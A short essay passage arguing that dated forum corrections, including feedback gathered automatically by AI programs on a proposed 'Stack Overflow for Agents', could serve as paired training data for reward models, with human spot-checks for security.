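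Corrections would be the best training material if the forum recorded the date of each one and the fault it fixed. The versions before and after an edit are nearly the same length and in the same style, so a reward model can't tell them apart by superficial features and has to learn to recognise the fault. Askell and colleagues already used Wikipedia edits in roughly this way, but those pairs mostly taught a model to recognise vandalism. The date matters because a model should not learn that an answer was always wrong if it was right for version 2 of a library but wrong for version 3.

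Stack Overflow for Agents could collect some of this feedback automatically, since an AI program can run a proposed fix and report the result with the exact software versions. Like any test, these runs could miss flaws, and programs built on similar models may miss the same ones. Human specialists would still need to check a sample, particularly for security.

Even a much smaller forum could supply enough of these records to be useful. If it received a thousand questions a month and each produced one checked comparison, it would supply 12,000 a year, more than the 6,796 trusted comparisons that Driss and colleagues needed to reweight their training data.
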